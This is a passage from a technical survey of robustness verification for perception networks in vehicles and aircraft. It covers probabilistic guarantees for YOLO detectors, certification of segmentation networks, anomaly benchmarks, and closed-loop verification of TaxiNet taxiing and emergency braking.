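Liu and colleagues avoid the memory problem by asking a different question. Instead of asking whether any allowed change could make the detector lose an object, they ask how often random noise would do so. An object counts as lost if, after NMS, no remaining box has the right class and an IoU with the true box of at least a chosen threshold, either 0.5 or 0.7. The guarantee has the form

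P(the detector still finds the object) ≥ 1 − α, with confidence at least 1 − β.

The probability refers to the noise, while the confidence refers to the random samples used to derive the guarantee, since an unlucky set of samples can make a detector look more reliable than it is. Researchers call such guarantees "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

The method has three steps. The first estimates how much noise can change each of the network's outputs. The method runs the network on 30,000 noisy copies of the image and records the largest change in each output. It then runs the network on 5,000 new noisy copies and finds the smallest factor c by which it can multiply all the recorded changes so that the resulting ranges cover every new output. For example, one score might change by at most 0.020 in the first batch and 0.022 in the second. If no other output exceeds its recorded change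 by a larger proportion, c is 1.1 and every range becomes 10% wider.

Because the second batch determines only one number, c, the required number of copies does not depend on how many outputs the network has. The published formula for it is

N ≥ (2/α) × (ln(1/β) + ln(2/α)) + 2.

For α = β = 0.0099, this gives about 2,007 copies, fewer than half of the 5,000 that Liu and colleagues used. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of noisy copies then produce outputs inside the ranges.

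The second step checks NMS for every combination of outputs within the ranges, without any sampling. It looks for one candidate box that meets two conditions:

- The box always has the right class, enough confidence and a high enough IoU with the true box.
- No box of the same class with a poor IoU could ever delete it.

If such a box exists, the detector cannot miss the object while its outputs stay within the ranges. NMS either keeps this box or removes it and keeps another box of the same class, and the second condition ensures that the other box is also good enough.

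In the earlier example, suppose noise can move A's score between 0.77 and 0.83 and B's between 0.74 and 0.79. B could then outscore A and delete it, so A fails the second condition. If B's score never rose above 0.76, A would pass. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation program, runs these checks in an average of 4.9 seconds per object. The check can be too strict because it requires one box to be right every time, even though a detector could keep finding the object through different boxes.

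The NMS check can also fail because the ranges are too wide. They allow A's lowest score to occur together with B's highest, even if no noisy image produces both. When the check fails, it returns a combination of outputs for which the detector would lose the object. The third step estimates how far this combination is from any output the network actually produces. If it is far enough, the method removes a ball of outputs around it and runs the NMS check again.

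Measuring that distance by sampling is unreliable, because with so many outputs even a combination that the network can produce may be far from every sample. Liu and colleagues therefore use a cautious formula. If B is the distance to the nearest of 2,000 samples and A the distance to the farthest, the radius of the ball is

(B − C(A − B)) / (1 + 2C), or zero if that is negative.

The constant C comes from measuring the same two distances for outputs the network is known to produce. If the nearest sample to such an output is typically 9 away and the farthest 12, C is 9/(12 − 9) = 3. For a suspicious combination with distances of 10 and 12, the radius is (10 − 6)/7, or about 0.57, far less than the radius of 10 obtained from the nearest sample alone.

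Each round of refinement weakens the guarantee by about one percentage point in both probability and confidence, so Liu and colleagues used only one round. If the method certifies an object, then with at least 98% confidence, noise makes the detector lose it at most 2% of the time. This takes 37,000 noisy copies, because the third step reuses those from the first and needs only 2,000 more. The detector may still be robust on an object that the method doesn't certify.

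### Results on full-size detectors

Liu and colleagues tested eight unmodified networks, a medium and a large version each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11. They used 100 photographs, with 527 objects in total, from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The noise changed each pixel value independently by up to one or two grey levels out of 255.

To check the certificates, they ran each network on a million more noisy copies per object. The table shows results for four of the eight networks at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

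| Network | Robust objects, noise up to 1 level | Share of these certified | Robust objects, noise up to 2 levels | Share of these certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11, large | 390 | 94.9% | 379 | 85.2% |
| YOLOv8, medium | 376 | 97.3% | 361 | 93.9% |
| YOLOv5, large | 387 | 94.8% | 372 | 90.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 374 | 95.7% | 365 | 85.8% |

The method certified most of the objects that the larger test found to be robust. Across all eight networks and both noise levels, between 98.6% and 100% of the certified objects were robust in the larger test. For the large YOLO11 network at the lower noise level, the percentages correspond to about 374 certificates, four of them for objects that failed the test. Those four don't necessarily contradict the guarantee, which allows the detector to lose a certified object up to 2% of the time.

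Even the best network was not robust for 137 of the 527 objects (26%). It probably misses some of these without any noise, but the published counts don't list them separately.

Refinement raised the guaranteed IoU by an average of 0.08 to 0.10 at the lower noise level and 0.11 to 0.17 at the higher one. Liu and colleagues also tested the large YOLO11 network on 40 images from their own autonomous vehicles, and every certificate held. The noise in this test was even weaker, at most two thirds of a grey level.

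The method can also check for false appearances, meaning boxes in the final output that don't match any real object, if only the condition in the second step is changed. In a very small test on ten COCO images, it produced no false certificates for three kinds of noise. For two of them, it certified 92.31% of the robust cases, which is consistent with 12 out of 13.

### How strong the 98% guarantee is

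An engineer could get the same guarantee about lost objects with far fewer samples. The simplest way is to run the whole detector, including NMS, on noisy copies of the image and check whether it still finds the object in each one. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, 194 copies without a failure are enough, because a detector that lost the object 2% of the time would have a 0.98^194 chance, just under 2%, of passing them all. With 37,000 copies and no failures, the engineer could claim a failure rate below about 0.011%, nearly 200 times lower than the 2% in the guarantee.

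Liu and colleagues instead compare their 37,000 samples with the more than 11 million that an existing sampling method would need. The larger figure comes from calculating a separate bound for each of the 25,200 candidate boxes, but not all of those bounds are needed to check whether the detector still reports one particular object.

Their method has one advantage over the simple test: it checks combinations of outputs that none of the samples produced, so an object that the detector only just finds in every sample may not get a certificate. This safety margin may explain why so few certificates failed in the test with a million copies. But the experiments don't include the simple test, so they can't show whether the margin is worth the extra work.

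A failure rate of 2% would also be high for a vehicle. At 30 frames a second, with independent noise in each frame, the detector would lose the object about once every 1.7 seconds. A tracking program could bridge a gap of one frame, but the safety case would then need evidence about the tracker too. The confidence level applies to each object separately. If an engineer certifies 1,000 objects at 98% confidence, up to 20 of the certificates could be false on average.

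The small size of the noise is another limitation, because a camera in poor light can easily produce noise of more than two grey levels. Liu and colleagues did not use larger changes because a few samples were then enough to make the detectors fail. The method works with any noise that a computer can generate at random, so an engineer could replace the uniform noise with a model of a particular camera or of rain.

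These guarantees do not protect against deliberate changes. Liu and colleagues also attacked the detectors with projected gradient descent, under the same limits on pixel changes. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the IoU after the attack differed from the guaranteed IoU by 0.42 to 0.53 on average, depending on the network and noise level. They treat this gap as a measure of accuracy, because the gap for the older sampling method was larger. But most objects had a guaranteed IoU above 0.5, so a gap this large almost certainly means that the attack usually pushed the IoU far below the guaranteed value. The guarantee still holds, because random noise would almost never produce such an image.

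### Deterministic proofs and modified detectors

A deterministic proof also covers the attacker's image, and it requires no assumption about how likely each change is. Liu and colleagues argue that products often don't need such a strong guarantee. They consider a detector acceptable in practice if it copes with common sensor noise nearly all the time, and they say that requiring robustness to every possible change tends to make it less accurate. This loss of accuracy matches the results for provable classifiers of photographs, but their argument depends on nobody having a reason to attack the system.

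Deterministic methods have so far dealt with smaller problems. According to Liu and colleagues, earlier methods from 2024, including the one by Cohen and colleagues for runways, could handle networks with two or three convolutional layers and two or three further layers, and left out NMS. IoUCert, by Brückner and colleagues, handled larger networks, SSD and a small YOLOv3, but only for images with a single runway. With several objects, it would also have to determine which boxes NMS could delete.

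Median smoothing, which other researchers proposed in 2020, changes the detector instead. It runs the original detector on many noisy copies of each image and outputs the median of the results. A few extreme results have little effect on a median, so one can calculate how far a change to the image could move it. The guarantee applies only to this smoothed detector, and the vehicle would have to process many copies of every frame. On 50 COCO images with the large YOLO11 network, between 96% and 99% of the objects certified by median smoothing were robust, compared with 98% to 100% for the method of Liu and colleagues.

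Parts of their method also work without sampling. For a small runway network from Cohen and colleagues, they calculated guaranteed output ranges and guaranteed distances for the refinement step, and the refinement again raised the lower bound on the IoU. The NMS check never uses sampling, so if a verifier could supply guaranteed ranges for a detector as small as the competition's 845-box network, it could turn those ranges into a deterministic proof that includes NMS.

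## Labelling every pixel, from digits to road scenes

A box around a car includes some of the road behind it, which rarely matters for braking. Steering also requires locating the line where the road ends and the pavement begins, which a box can't describe. Segmentation networks therefore give every pixel a class. For each pixel, they compute one score per class and choose the class with the highest score, so a single image involves thousands or millions of classifications. Some pixels, usually along the edges of objects, change label with almost any alteration to the image. Few networks could pass a test that required every pixel to keep its label, so researchers have to decide how many label changes to accept.

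### Digits with a label for each pixel

M2NIST is a toy benchmark for this task. Each image is 64 by 84 pixels and contains up to three MNIST digits that don't overlap. Each of the 5,376 pixels has one of eleven correct labels, either one of the ten digits or background. A network must therefore compute 59,136 scores per image, compared with ten for a digit classifier.

*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended verification from classifiers to segmentation networks. Its tool, NNV, works through the network layer by layer and calculates a set that contains every output an allowed change to the input could produce. To keep this set small, NNV solves optimisation problems that find the lowest and highest possible inputs to individual neurons. The user can skip a share of these problems and accept looser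 bounds for the neurons affected. The set still contains every possible output, so the proofs remain sound, but the tool reaches a conclusion about fewer pixels.

Suppose the network originally labels a pixel "3". Under every allowed change, its score for "3" lies between 2.1 and 2.6, its score for background lies between 1.2 and 1.9, and all other scores are lower. The label can't change, so the pixel is robust. If the background score could reach 2.3, the two ranges would overlap and the pixel's status would be unknown. A pixel is non-robust if some other class has the highest score under every allowed change. This test compares the label with the network's original output, so a pixel the network mislabels can still count as robust.

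The robustness value is the share of pixels that are robust. The robust IoU is the IoU between each class's regions in the original and verified label images, averaged over the classes.

Pal, Lee and Johnson (2023), in *Benchmark*, illustrate both measures with a 4-by-4-pixel image in which three pixels belong to a "1" and thirteen to the background. Darkening two pixels by one grey level makes an imaginary network label two background pixels as "7". The robustness value is 14/16, or 0.875. The IoU is 11/13 for the background, 1 for the "1", and 0 for the "7" because the original output contained no "7". The average IoU is therefore 0.62. Both results fall below the suggested minimums of 0.9 for the robustness value and 0.8 for the robust IoU.

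Ordinary accuracy also depends heavily on how it is measured. Pal and colleagues collected five M2NIST networks, three of them from the 2021 study. All five label between 96.6% and 98.0% of pixels correctly, but their mean IoU ranges from 0.62 to 0.83. The network with the highest mean IoU has a lower pixel accuracy than three of the others. Most of each image is background, so a network can mislabel many digits and still label nearly all pixels correctly.

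Pal and colleagues intended these networks as a benchmark for VNN-COMP, but their published verification results cover only single MNIST digits. In each of 100 images, they let up to five bright pixels darken by one grey level out of 255. On average, at least 783.88 of the 784 pixels remained robust and the robust IoU stayed above 0.97, which is unsurprising for such a small change.

The 2021 experiments also suggest how to design a network that is easier to verify. Networks did well on both accuracy and robustness if they shrank the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, enlarged it again with transposed convolutions, and had few ReLU layers. Averaging and transposed convolution are linear operations, so the tool can calculate their effect on the set exactly. It has to approximate the effect of many of the ReLU neurons, and the errors build up from layer to layer.

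### Finding sixteen points on a runway

Many segmentation networks are U-Nets, which shrink the image to summarise its content and then enlarge it back to full size. Extra connections carry fine detail from the first half of the network to the second. In 2022, VNN-COMP introduced a reduced U-Net with only two classes, car and background. It used photographs from Carvana, an online car dealer.

In *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*, Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) verified the robustness of a larger U-Net that Boeing developed as part of a prototype landing system. The network looks for 16 points with known real-world positions, including the four corners of the runway. For each point, it outputs a heatmap that scores every pixel on how likely it is to be that point, and the highest-scoring pixel becomes the answer. A geometric calculation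 then uses the 16 pixels to work out the aircraft's position and orientation.

The network has about 2 million weights, 1.6 million non-linear elements and 75 layers, compared with 22 layers in the 2021 study's segmentation networks. Even so, the system first reduces each camera image from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112.

Kouvaros and colleagues extended a complete verifier called Venus to handle the U-Net's connections and layers. To save computation, Venus first uses quick, loose bounds to show that some neurons are always on or always off, then applies its more precise method only to the rest. The property to be verified was that all 16 points stay at exactly the same pixels. The table shows the main results for 20 images, with a limit of three hours per question.

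| Largest change | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness, 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast, 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast, 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise, 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

As with the Airbus runway classifier, brightness and contrast are much easier than noise, partly because each varies only one number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels, so the result is useful for the 16 images that passed. The contrast figures presumably describe how far the multiplier may move from 1, since the formula as published would multiply the image by a number close to zero and turn it almost black.

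The noise proofs cover only minute changes to pixel values. One grey level is about 0.004, nearly 400,000 times the noise of 0.00000001 in the table. For any pixel brighter than a quarter of full white, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round such a small change away. Kouvaros and colleagues also proved robustness to noise of 10⁻¹³, which is 100,000 times smaller.

Camera noise would be much larger than the noise in the proofs. Each pixel of the small image represents about 1,000 camera pixels. If the system averages them, independent noise of one grey level shrinks to roughly a thirtieth of a level, or 0.0001. That is still over 10,000 times the noise in the proofs, and it falls between 0.00000001 and 0.001, a range in which the study did not test noise across the whole image.

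When Kouvaros and colleagues limited the noise to small areas around the 16 points, the network did better. It was robust to noise of 0.01 on all the images when the neighbourhoods were of size 2, but on none of them when the size was 64. Local noise could represent a patch of dirt or glare, although dirt would change pixels by far more than 0.01.

The property is very strict. A counterexample may have moved one point by a single pixel, which corresponds to about 36 pixels across the original image. Whether this shift matters depends on how much it changes the calculated position and how much position error the landing system can tolerate. A useful next step would be to prove a bound on the position error instead.

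### Two million statistical tests

A road scene from Cityscapes, a standard collection of street photographs, has 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or 2,097,152 labels to certify. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) replaces exact bounds with random sampling. Like median smoothing for detectors, the method changes the system it certifies. The changed system runs a base network on many noisy copies of the image and gives each pixel its most frequent label.

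If a pixel's most common label has a probability above a threshold τ, that label can't change when someone alters the image by a total distance of up to

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability τ. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17. Unlike the guarantees for YOLO networks under random noise, this guarantee also covers deliberate attacks within the radius.

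The distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so a single limit applies to the attacker's changes across the entire image. With a limit of 0.17, an attacker could change one colour value by 43 grey levels, or about 1,850 colour values by one level each. The image has 6.3 million colour values, so the guarantee does not cover even a one-level change in brightness across the whole image.

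Nobody can calculate the probability of a label exactly, so the method has to estimate it from samples, and each estimate may be wrong. If every pixel had its own error limit of 0.001, up to about 2,100 pixels in a single image could receive false certificates on average. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error among the pixels:

0.001 / 2,097,152 ≈ 0.0000000005, or about 5 in 10 billion for each pixel.

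The method can meet this limit with 100 noisy copies when τ = 0.75. To certify a single pixel with an error limit of 0.001, at least 89 copies must agree on the label. Correcting for two million pixels raises that number to 98. With τ = 0.95, 100 copies would not be enough even if they all agreed, and the method needs at least 419. Fischer and colleagues used 500 for that threshold.

They preferred the Holm correction, which tests the clearest pixels first and relaxes the limit as pixels pass. In the example with τ = 0.75, once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 matching copies are enough for each remaining pixel. The overall chance of any false certificate is still at most 0.001.

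The method also abstains on pixels whose label varies too much between noisy copies. To show why this matters, Fischer and colleagues simulated a network that labels 100 components, one of which has five times the error rate of the others. Methods that had to certify all the components together failed because of that one. With 1,000 samples, the new method certified nearly all the other components. This toy problem isolates a difficulty that would be hard to see in a street scene, where thousands of pixels are unstable for different reasons.

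The table shows some of the results for 100 Cityscapes images. "Half size" means the method shrinks the image to half its width and height before running the network, then enlarges the result.

| Network | Radius | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 97% | 0.81 | – | 0.5 |
| Trained on noisy images | – | 91% | 0.57 | – | 0.5 |
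| Smoothed | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Smoothed, more noise | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
| Smoothed, more noise, half size | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |

The first smoothed network loses 9 percentage points of pixel accuracy relative to the ordinary one, but its mean IoU falls from 0.81 to 0.59. Mean IoU gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, so the losses are probably mostly in the rarer classes. An engineer who looked only at pixel accuracy could easily miss this. Most of the drop comes from training on noisy images, which smoothing requires because an ordinary network performs poorly with so much noise.

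Shrinking the image helps at the higher noise level because it averages away some of the noise, but it also removes detail from distant objects. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because each image takes a minute and a half and a vehicle may need 30 labelled images a second.

On Pascal Context, which has more varied photographs and 59 classes, certification at the smaller radius lowered pixel accuracy from 77% to 55% and mean IoU from 0.42 to 0.22. The method abstained on 22% of the pixels. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the kind of scene, even among real photographs.

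The method abstains mostly where two classes meet, which affects small objects more than large ones. About 4% of the pixels in a 100 by 100 pixel square lie on its edge, compared with 64% in a 5 by 5 pixel square. The method may therefore be likely to abstain on almost every pixel of a distant pedestrian.

In *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) reduce abstentions by allowing broader labels. If noise makes a pixel's predicted label alternate between "car" and "truck", their method can still certify the pixel as "vehicle". The broader label is often enough for braking, but less useful for predicting how the vehicle will move.

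### One test for the whole image

Conformal prediction avoids two million separate tests. As in Liu and colleagues' method for YOLO networks, it reduces each noisy copy to one number, the largest scaled deviation anywhere in the output. A limit on that number limits every class score of every pixel at once.

With so many scores, however, a single unusual pixel can widen the ranges for all the others. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, describes a method for narrowing these ranges. It trains a small network to imitate the large one, calculates a set guaranteed to contain the small network's outputs, and uses conformal prediction to add a margin for the difference between the two networks. The margin can be small if the imitation is good. But training and verifying the small network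 became impractical when many pixels could change.

In a follow-up, *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) replace the small network with a collection of sampled outputs. They run the original network on up to 4,000 altered images and consider every possible weighted average of the outputs. For each new altered image, they find the weighted average closest to the network's output and measure the difference. They then use conformal prediction to set a margin large enough to cover this difference.

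For example, if one class score ranges from 2.0 to 2.4 in the sampled outputs and the margin is 0.1, the method treats any score from 1.9 to 2.5 as possible. If the lower end of this range is above the upper end of every other class's range, the pixel's label is settled. Setting the margins takes another 8,000 altered images. With 99.7% confidence, the resulting ranges contain all the scores for at least 99.9% of random changes.

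The next table shows how far these methods have scaled. The M2NIST figures come from *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for NNV, the same group's verification tool. Coverage is the share of random changes that the guarantee covers.

| Images | Labels per image | Network weights | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2NIST digits | 5,376 | 6.8 million | 99.99% | 5.4 minutes |
| Lung X-rays | 262,144 | 14.8 million | 99.9% | 5.6 minutes |
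| CamVid street scenes | 691,200 | 12.5 million | 99.9% | 18.3 minutes |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 131,072 | 65.9 million | 99% | 3.5 minutes |

The increase in scale is impressive because exact tools ran out of memory on the large networks. But the Cityscapes result used the basic method without sampled averages, and its coverage was lower. The network also labelled an image reduced to 256 by 512 pixels, whereas Fischer and colleagues certified the full-size image, which has 16 times as many labels.

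According to NNV's tutorial, the conformal approach left fewer than 0.08% of Cityscapes pixels without a certificate, compared with 7% to 39% for the smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues and 5% to 28% for the hierarchical version. The percentages are not directly comparable because the guarantees are very different. Smoothing covers every change within its radius, including the worst one an attacker could find. The conformal guarantee, like the one for YOLO networks, covers only random changes, and it allows up to 1% of them to fall outside the calculated ranges. However, the conformal method leaves the network unmodified, so the network can run at its normal speed in the vehicle.

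*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) presents a different approach that involves no sampling. According to slides from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, the approach uses 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that the output never changes by a greater distance than the input.

A limit of this kind bounds how many pixel labels an attack can change across an image. If an attacker may change the image by a distance of 0.25, the class scores of all the pixels together can change by at most 0.25. To change one pixel's label, the attacker has to close the gap between its two highest scores. Closing a gap of 0.01 requires a squared change of at least 0.01²/2 = 0.00005, and the squared changes across all pixels can total at most 0.25² = 0.0625. If every pixel has a gap of at least 0.01, the attack can therefore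 change at most 0.0625/0.00005 = 1,250 labels.

According to the slides, such certificates can show how far pixel accuracy can fall for a given amount of noise, or how much noise it takes to cause a given fall, such as 30%. Either result would be easier to include in a safety case than a list of two million certificates. But a bound of 1,250 pixels doesn't specify where they are, and they could all belong to one pedestrian.

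### Objects that have no label

All these methods check whether a small change to the input can alter the network's output. They don't address objects that fit none of the network's classes, such as a mattress lying on a motorway. Networks trained on Cityscapes usually choose between 19 classes, none of which is "mattress", so they have to label it as something else. If a network confidently labels the mattress as road, these methods can only prove that small changes to the input won't alter that wrong label.

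Researchers have built separate benchmarks for unfamiliar objects. Fishyscapes, which Blum and colleagues introduced in 2019, includes Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from other photographs, as well as real photographs of small obstacles on roads. SegmentMeIfYouCan followed in 2021 with two sets of real photographs, one showing unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene and the other showing obstacles on the road ahead.

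Pasting makes it easy to produce many examples with exact labels, which is also the appeal of M2NIST. But a network might respond to the unnatural edge around a pasted object, or to a difference in lighting, and fail to detect the same object in a real scene. Real photographs avoid this problem, but collecting and labelling them takes much more work, so they cover fewer objects and conditions.

Methods for this task give each pixel an anomaly score. A simple choice is one minus the probability of the most likely class, so a pixel that the network labels "road" with a probability of 0.6 scores 0.4. This works only if the highest class probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* compares older networks with newer ones based on transformers and finds that the newer ones are much more robust, but that their uncertainty estimates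 are not more reliable overall. A developer therefore can't assume that a network with better robustness results will also be better at detecting unfamiliar objects.

One common measure is the share of normal pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. In a Cityscapes image, even a rate of 1% means about 20,000 wrongly flagged pixels, while an obstacle measuring 30 by 30 pixels has only 900. If the wrongly flagged pixels form clusters on the road, the vehicle may brake for no reason.

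A method can also catch 95% of anomalous pixels while missing far more than 5% of obstacles. Suppose the only obstacles in a test set are a nearby cow that covers 50,000 pixels and a distant box that covers 900. A method that finds the whole cow and misses the box catches 98% of the anomalous pixels but only half the obstacles.

The same problem affects ordinary segmentation scores. Missing a 900-pixel obstacle lowers the pixel accuracy of a Cityscapes image by only 0.04 percentage points. Mean IoU helps when a whole class is rare, but testers usually add up each class's pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so large objects outweigh small ones. If a network labels a nearby pedestrian of 50,000 pixels perfectly and misses a distant one of 500, the IoU for pedestrians is 50,000/50,500, or 0.99. These scores also hide the fact that small objects are often easier to attack than large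 ones.

Calibration can help control errors, although its guarantees may also apply only to average error. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* applies it to segmentation networks without access to their internal workings. If such a method limits the average share of pixels a network gets wrong, the network can miss every small obstacle and still stay within the limit.

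SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores whole objects. It groups neighbouring anomalous pixels into regions, compares the regions in the output with those in the correct labels, and counts how many objects the method has found and how many of its regions are false alarms. The missed box then counts as much as the cow. Testers still have to decide how much overlap counts as finding an object. An overlap of 50% may be enough for a box in the middle of the lane, since the vehicle will brake even if it detects only half the box. It may be too little for a long pole sticking out from a parked lorry, if the missing half is the part that crosses the lane.

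## Small complete systems: aircraft taxiing and emergency braking

Detecting half of a pole may be enough, depending on what the vehicle does next, but scores for boxes or pixels don't take that into account. Two testbeds combine simple images with steering or braking, so researchers can trace whether a perception error causes an accident or is harmless. TaxiNet is a network that helps keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. SMIRK is a simulated system that makes a car brake for pedestrians, and its developers have published a complete safety case for its perception component.

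### Steering with 128 pixels

TaxiNet, which is also the basis of the LinearizeNN benchmark in VNN-COMP, takes an image from a camera on the right wing of a small propeller aircraft. It estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the angle in degrees between its heading and the runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that takes images of 8 by 16 pixels. These have 128 input values, about a sixth as many as an MNIST digit. A program makes the images by cropping views from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, converting them to greyscale and shrinking them.

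A simple rule converts the two estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

An aircraft 2 metres off the centreline and pointing 3 degrees away from it therefore steers back by 1.48 + 1.32 = 2.8 degrees.

With this rule, some perception errors are harmless. If TaxiNet always overestimates p by half a metre, the aircraft settles half a metre to one side of the centreline, well within the runway, which extends 10 metres on each side. A test that counted every error above 0.4 metres as a failure would fail the network on every image, even though the aircraft was never in danger. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) compared large prediction errors with failures of the whole system and found that the errors were a poor guide to where the system would fail.

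### Replacing the camera with a generator

A proof about the whole system has to cover a loop. The aircraft's position determines the image, the image determines TaxiNet's estimates, the estimates determine the steering angle, and the steering determines the next position. A verifier can calculate every step except the one from position to image. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to mathematically describe all the images a real system might encounter.

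Katz and colleagues replaced this link with a generative adversarial network, in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes p, θ and two latent values as inputs. The latent values have no fixed meaning, but changing them produces different images for the same position. Katz and colleagues intended them to capture differences along the runway, such as whether a painted centreline dash is in view. As with the generator for sheared digits, the verifier can treat the generator and TaxiNet as one network, which here has four inputs instead of 128.

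The generator learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. Most verifiers could not handle a standard image generator, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate one.

They then divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles that any position in the cell and any allowed latent values could produce. The next position follows from

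new p = p + vΔt sin θ and new θ = θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ,

where v is the speed (5 metres per second), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 metres) and Δt the time step. Every cell that overlaps the resulting range counts as reachable. If no chain of reachable cells leads from a starting cell off the runway, that starting cell is safe.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere between the edges with a reasonably small heading error. The unproved cells on the runway are those where the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, probably with too little room to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, within 10 degrees of the right heading, reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. This second result doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway on the way,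 because an aircraft that starts at the very edge pointing outwards will cross the edge before it turns back.

The calculation includes some positions that the aircraft can't reach, because it rounds the reachable region up to whole cells at every step. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, reduced this error by calculating two steps at once and keeping track of how steering depends on position. This shrank the final region around the centre from 661 cells to 240. The proof still covers only the generator's images, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world.

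### Images that the generator cannot produce

The proof covers every image that the generator can make with latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. Katz and colleagues had trained the generator on values from −1 to 1 but narrowed the range because images near the extremes often had visible faults. A real camera can record many images outside this set. If the training data contain no wet runways or long evening shadows, the generator probably can't produce them, and the proof doesn't apply when the aircraft encounters them. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

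For each training image, a verifier found the closest image that the generator could make, and the distance between the two measured the gap. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. This measure clearly separated a good generator from a poor one that had failed to learn large parts of the centreline dashes.

However, a small distance between a real image and the nearest generated one doesn't make the proof apply to the real image. A distance of 1, spread evenly over 128 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.09, or 23 grey levels. The Airbus runway classifier was provably robust to noise of about that size on only around 1% of its images. TaxiNet is a different network, but its estimates for a real image and the nearest generated one could also differ a lot. A proof that covered every image within a set distance of a generated one would help, and Katz and colleagues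 suggested adding such noise in later work. The measure also uses the generator's own training images, so it provides no evidence about other runways.

Later tests found problems in conditions that a generator could easily miss. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* describes cases in which TaxiNet mistook other runway markings for the centreline, causing the whole system to fail. *SAVER* (2024), which introduces a toolbox for verification by sampling, added random noise to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. The experiment required 381 samples and did not support the claim that, after 100 metres, the aircraft would be within 1 metre of the centreline at least 90% of the time. This result doesn't contradict the proof, because the generator produces no such noise and an aircraft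 2 metres off the centreline is still on the runway.

### Better substitutes for the camera

Researchers disagree about what to do with the latent values. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*. They argue that nobody knows what range to allow for a number without physical meaning, so verifiers choose a wide one and have to consider images that the camera would never take. Their model makes one image for each position. It also learns to reproduce the controller's response, because an error in the image of the sky doesn't matter if the controller ignores the sky. On a simulated braking system and three simple control problems, the model was more accurate than a generative adversarial network, and the calculated range for the safety margin was 1.9 to 69 times narrower.

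However, a model with one image per position can't represent changes in light or weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent values but ties each one to a physical quantity, such as lighting. A range of latent values then corresponds to a range of conditions, so an engineer can state which conditions a proof covers. For both taxiing and emergency braking, the paper's model reproduced simulator images it had not seen in training more faithfully than adversarial generators, some of which had 130 times as many parameters. Tying latent values to physical quantities seems the more useful approach for a safety case, which has to name the conditions it covers.

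Cai and colleagues had introduced the braking problem, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. They divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With 20 braking decisions per second, simulations found a crash in 3,463 cells and the verifier proved 2,669 safe, which left 38.7% undecided. With five decisions per second, the undecided share fell to 3.5%, because fewer steps meant less accumulated rounding. But the slower controller also had 4.4% more unsafe cells, so an engineer who chose the design with fewer undecided cells could end up with a less safe car.

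Using the same kind of generator, Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell, either by proving it safe or by finding a crash. With their own image model, they also settled over 80% of cells for colour images, which nobody had verified before. But Katz, Geng, Akinwande and their colleagues all trained their image models on simulator images, so their comparisons don't measure how closely those models match a real camera.

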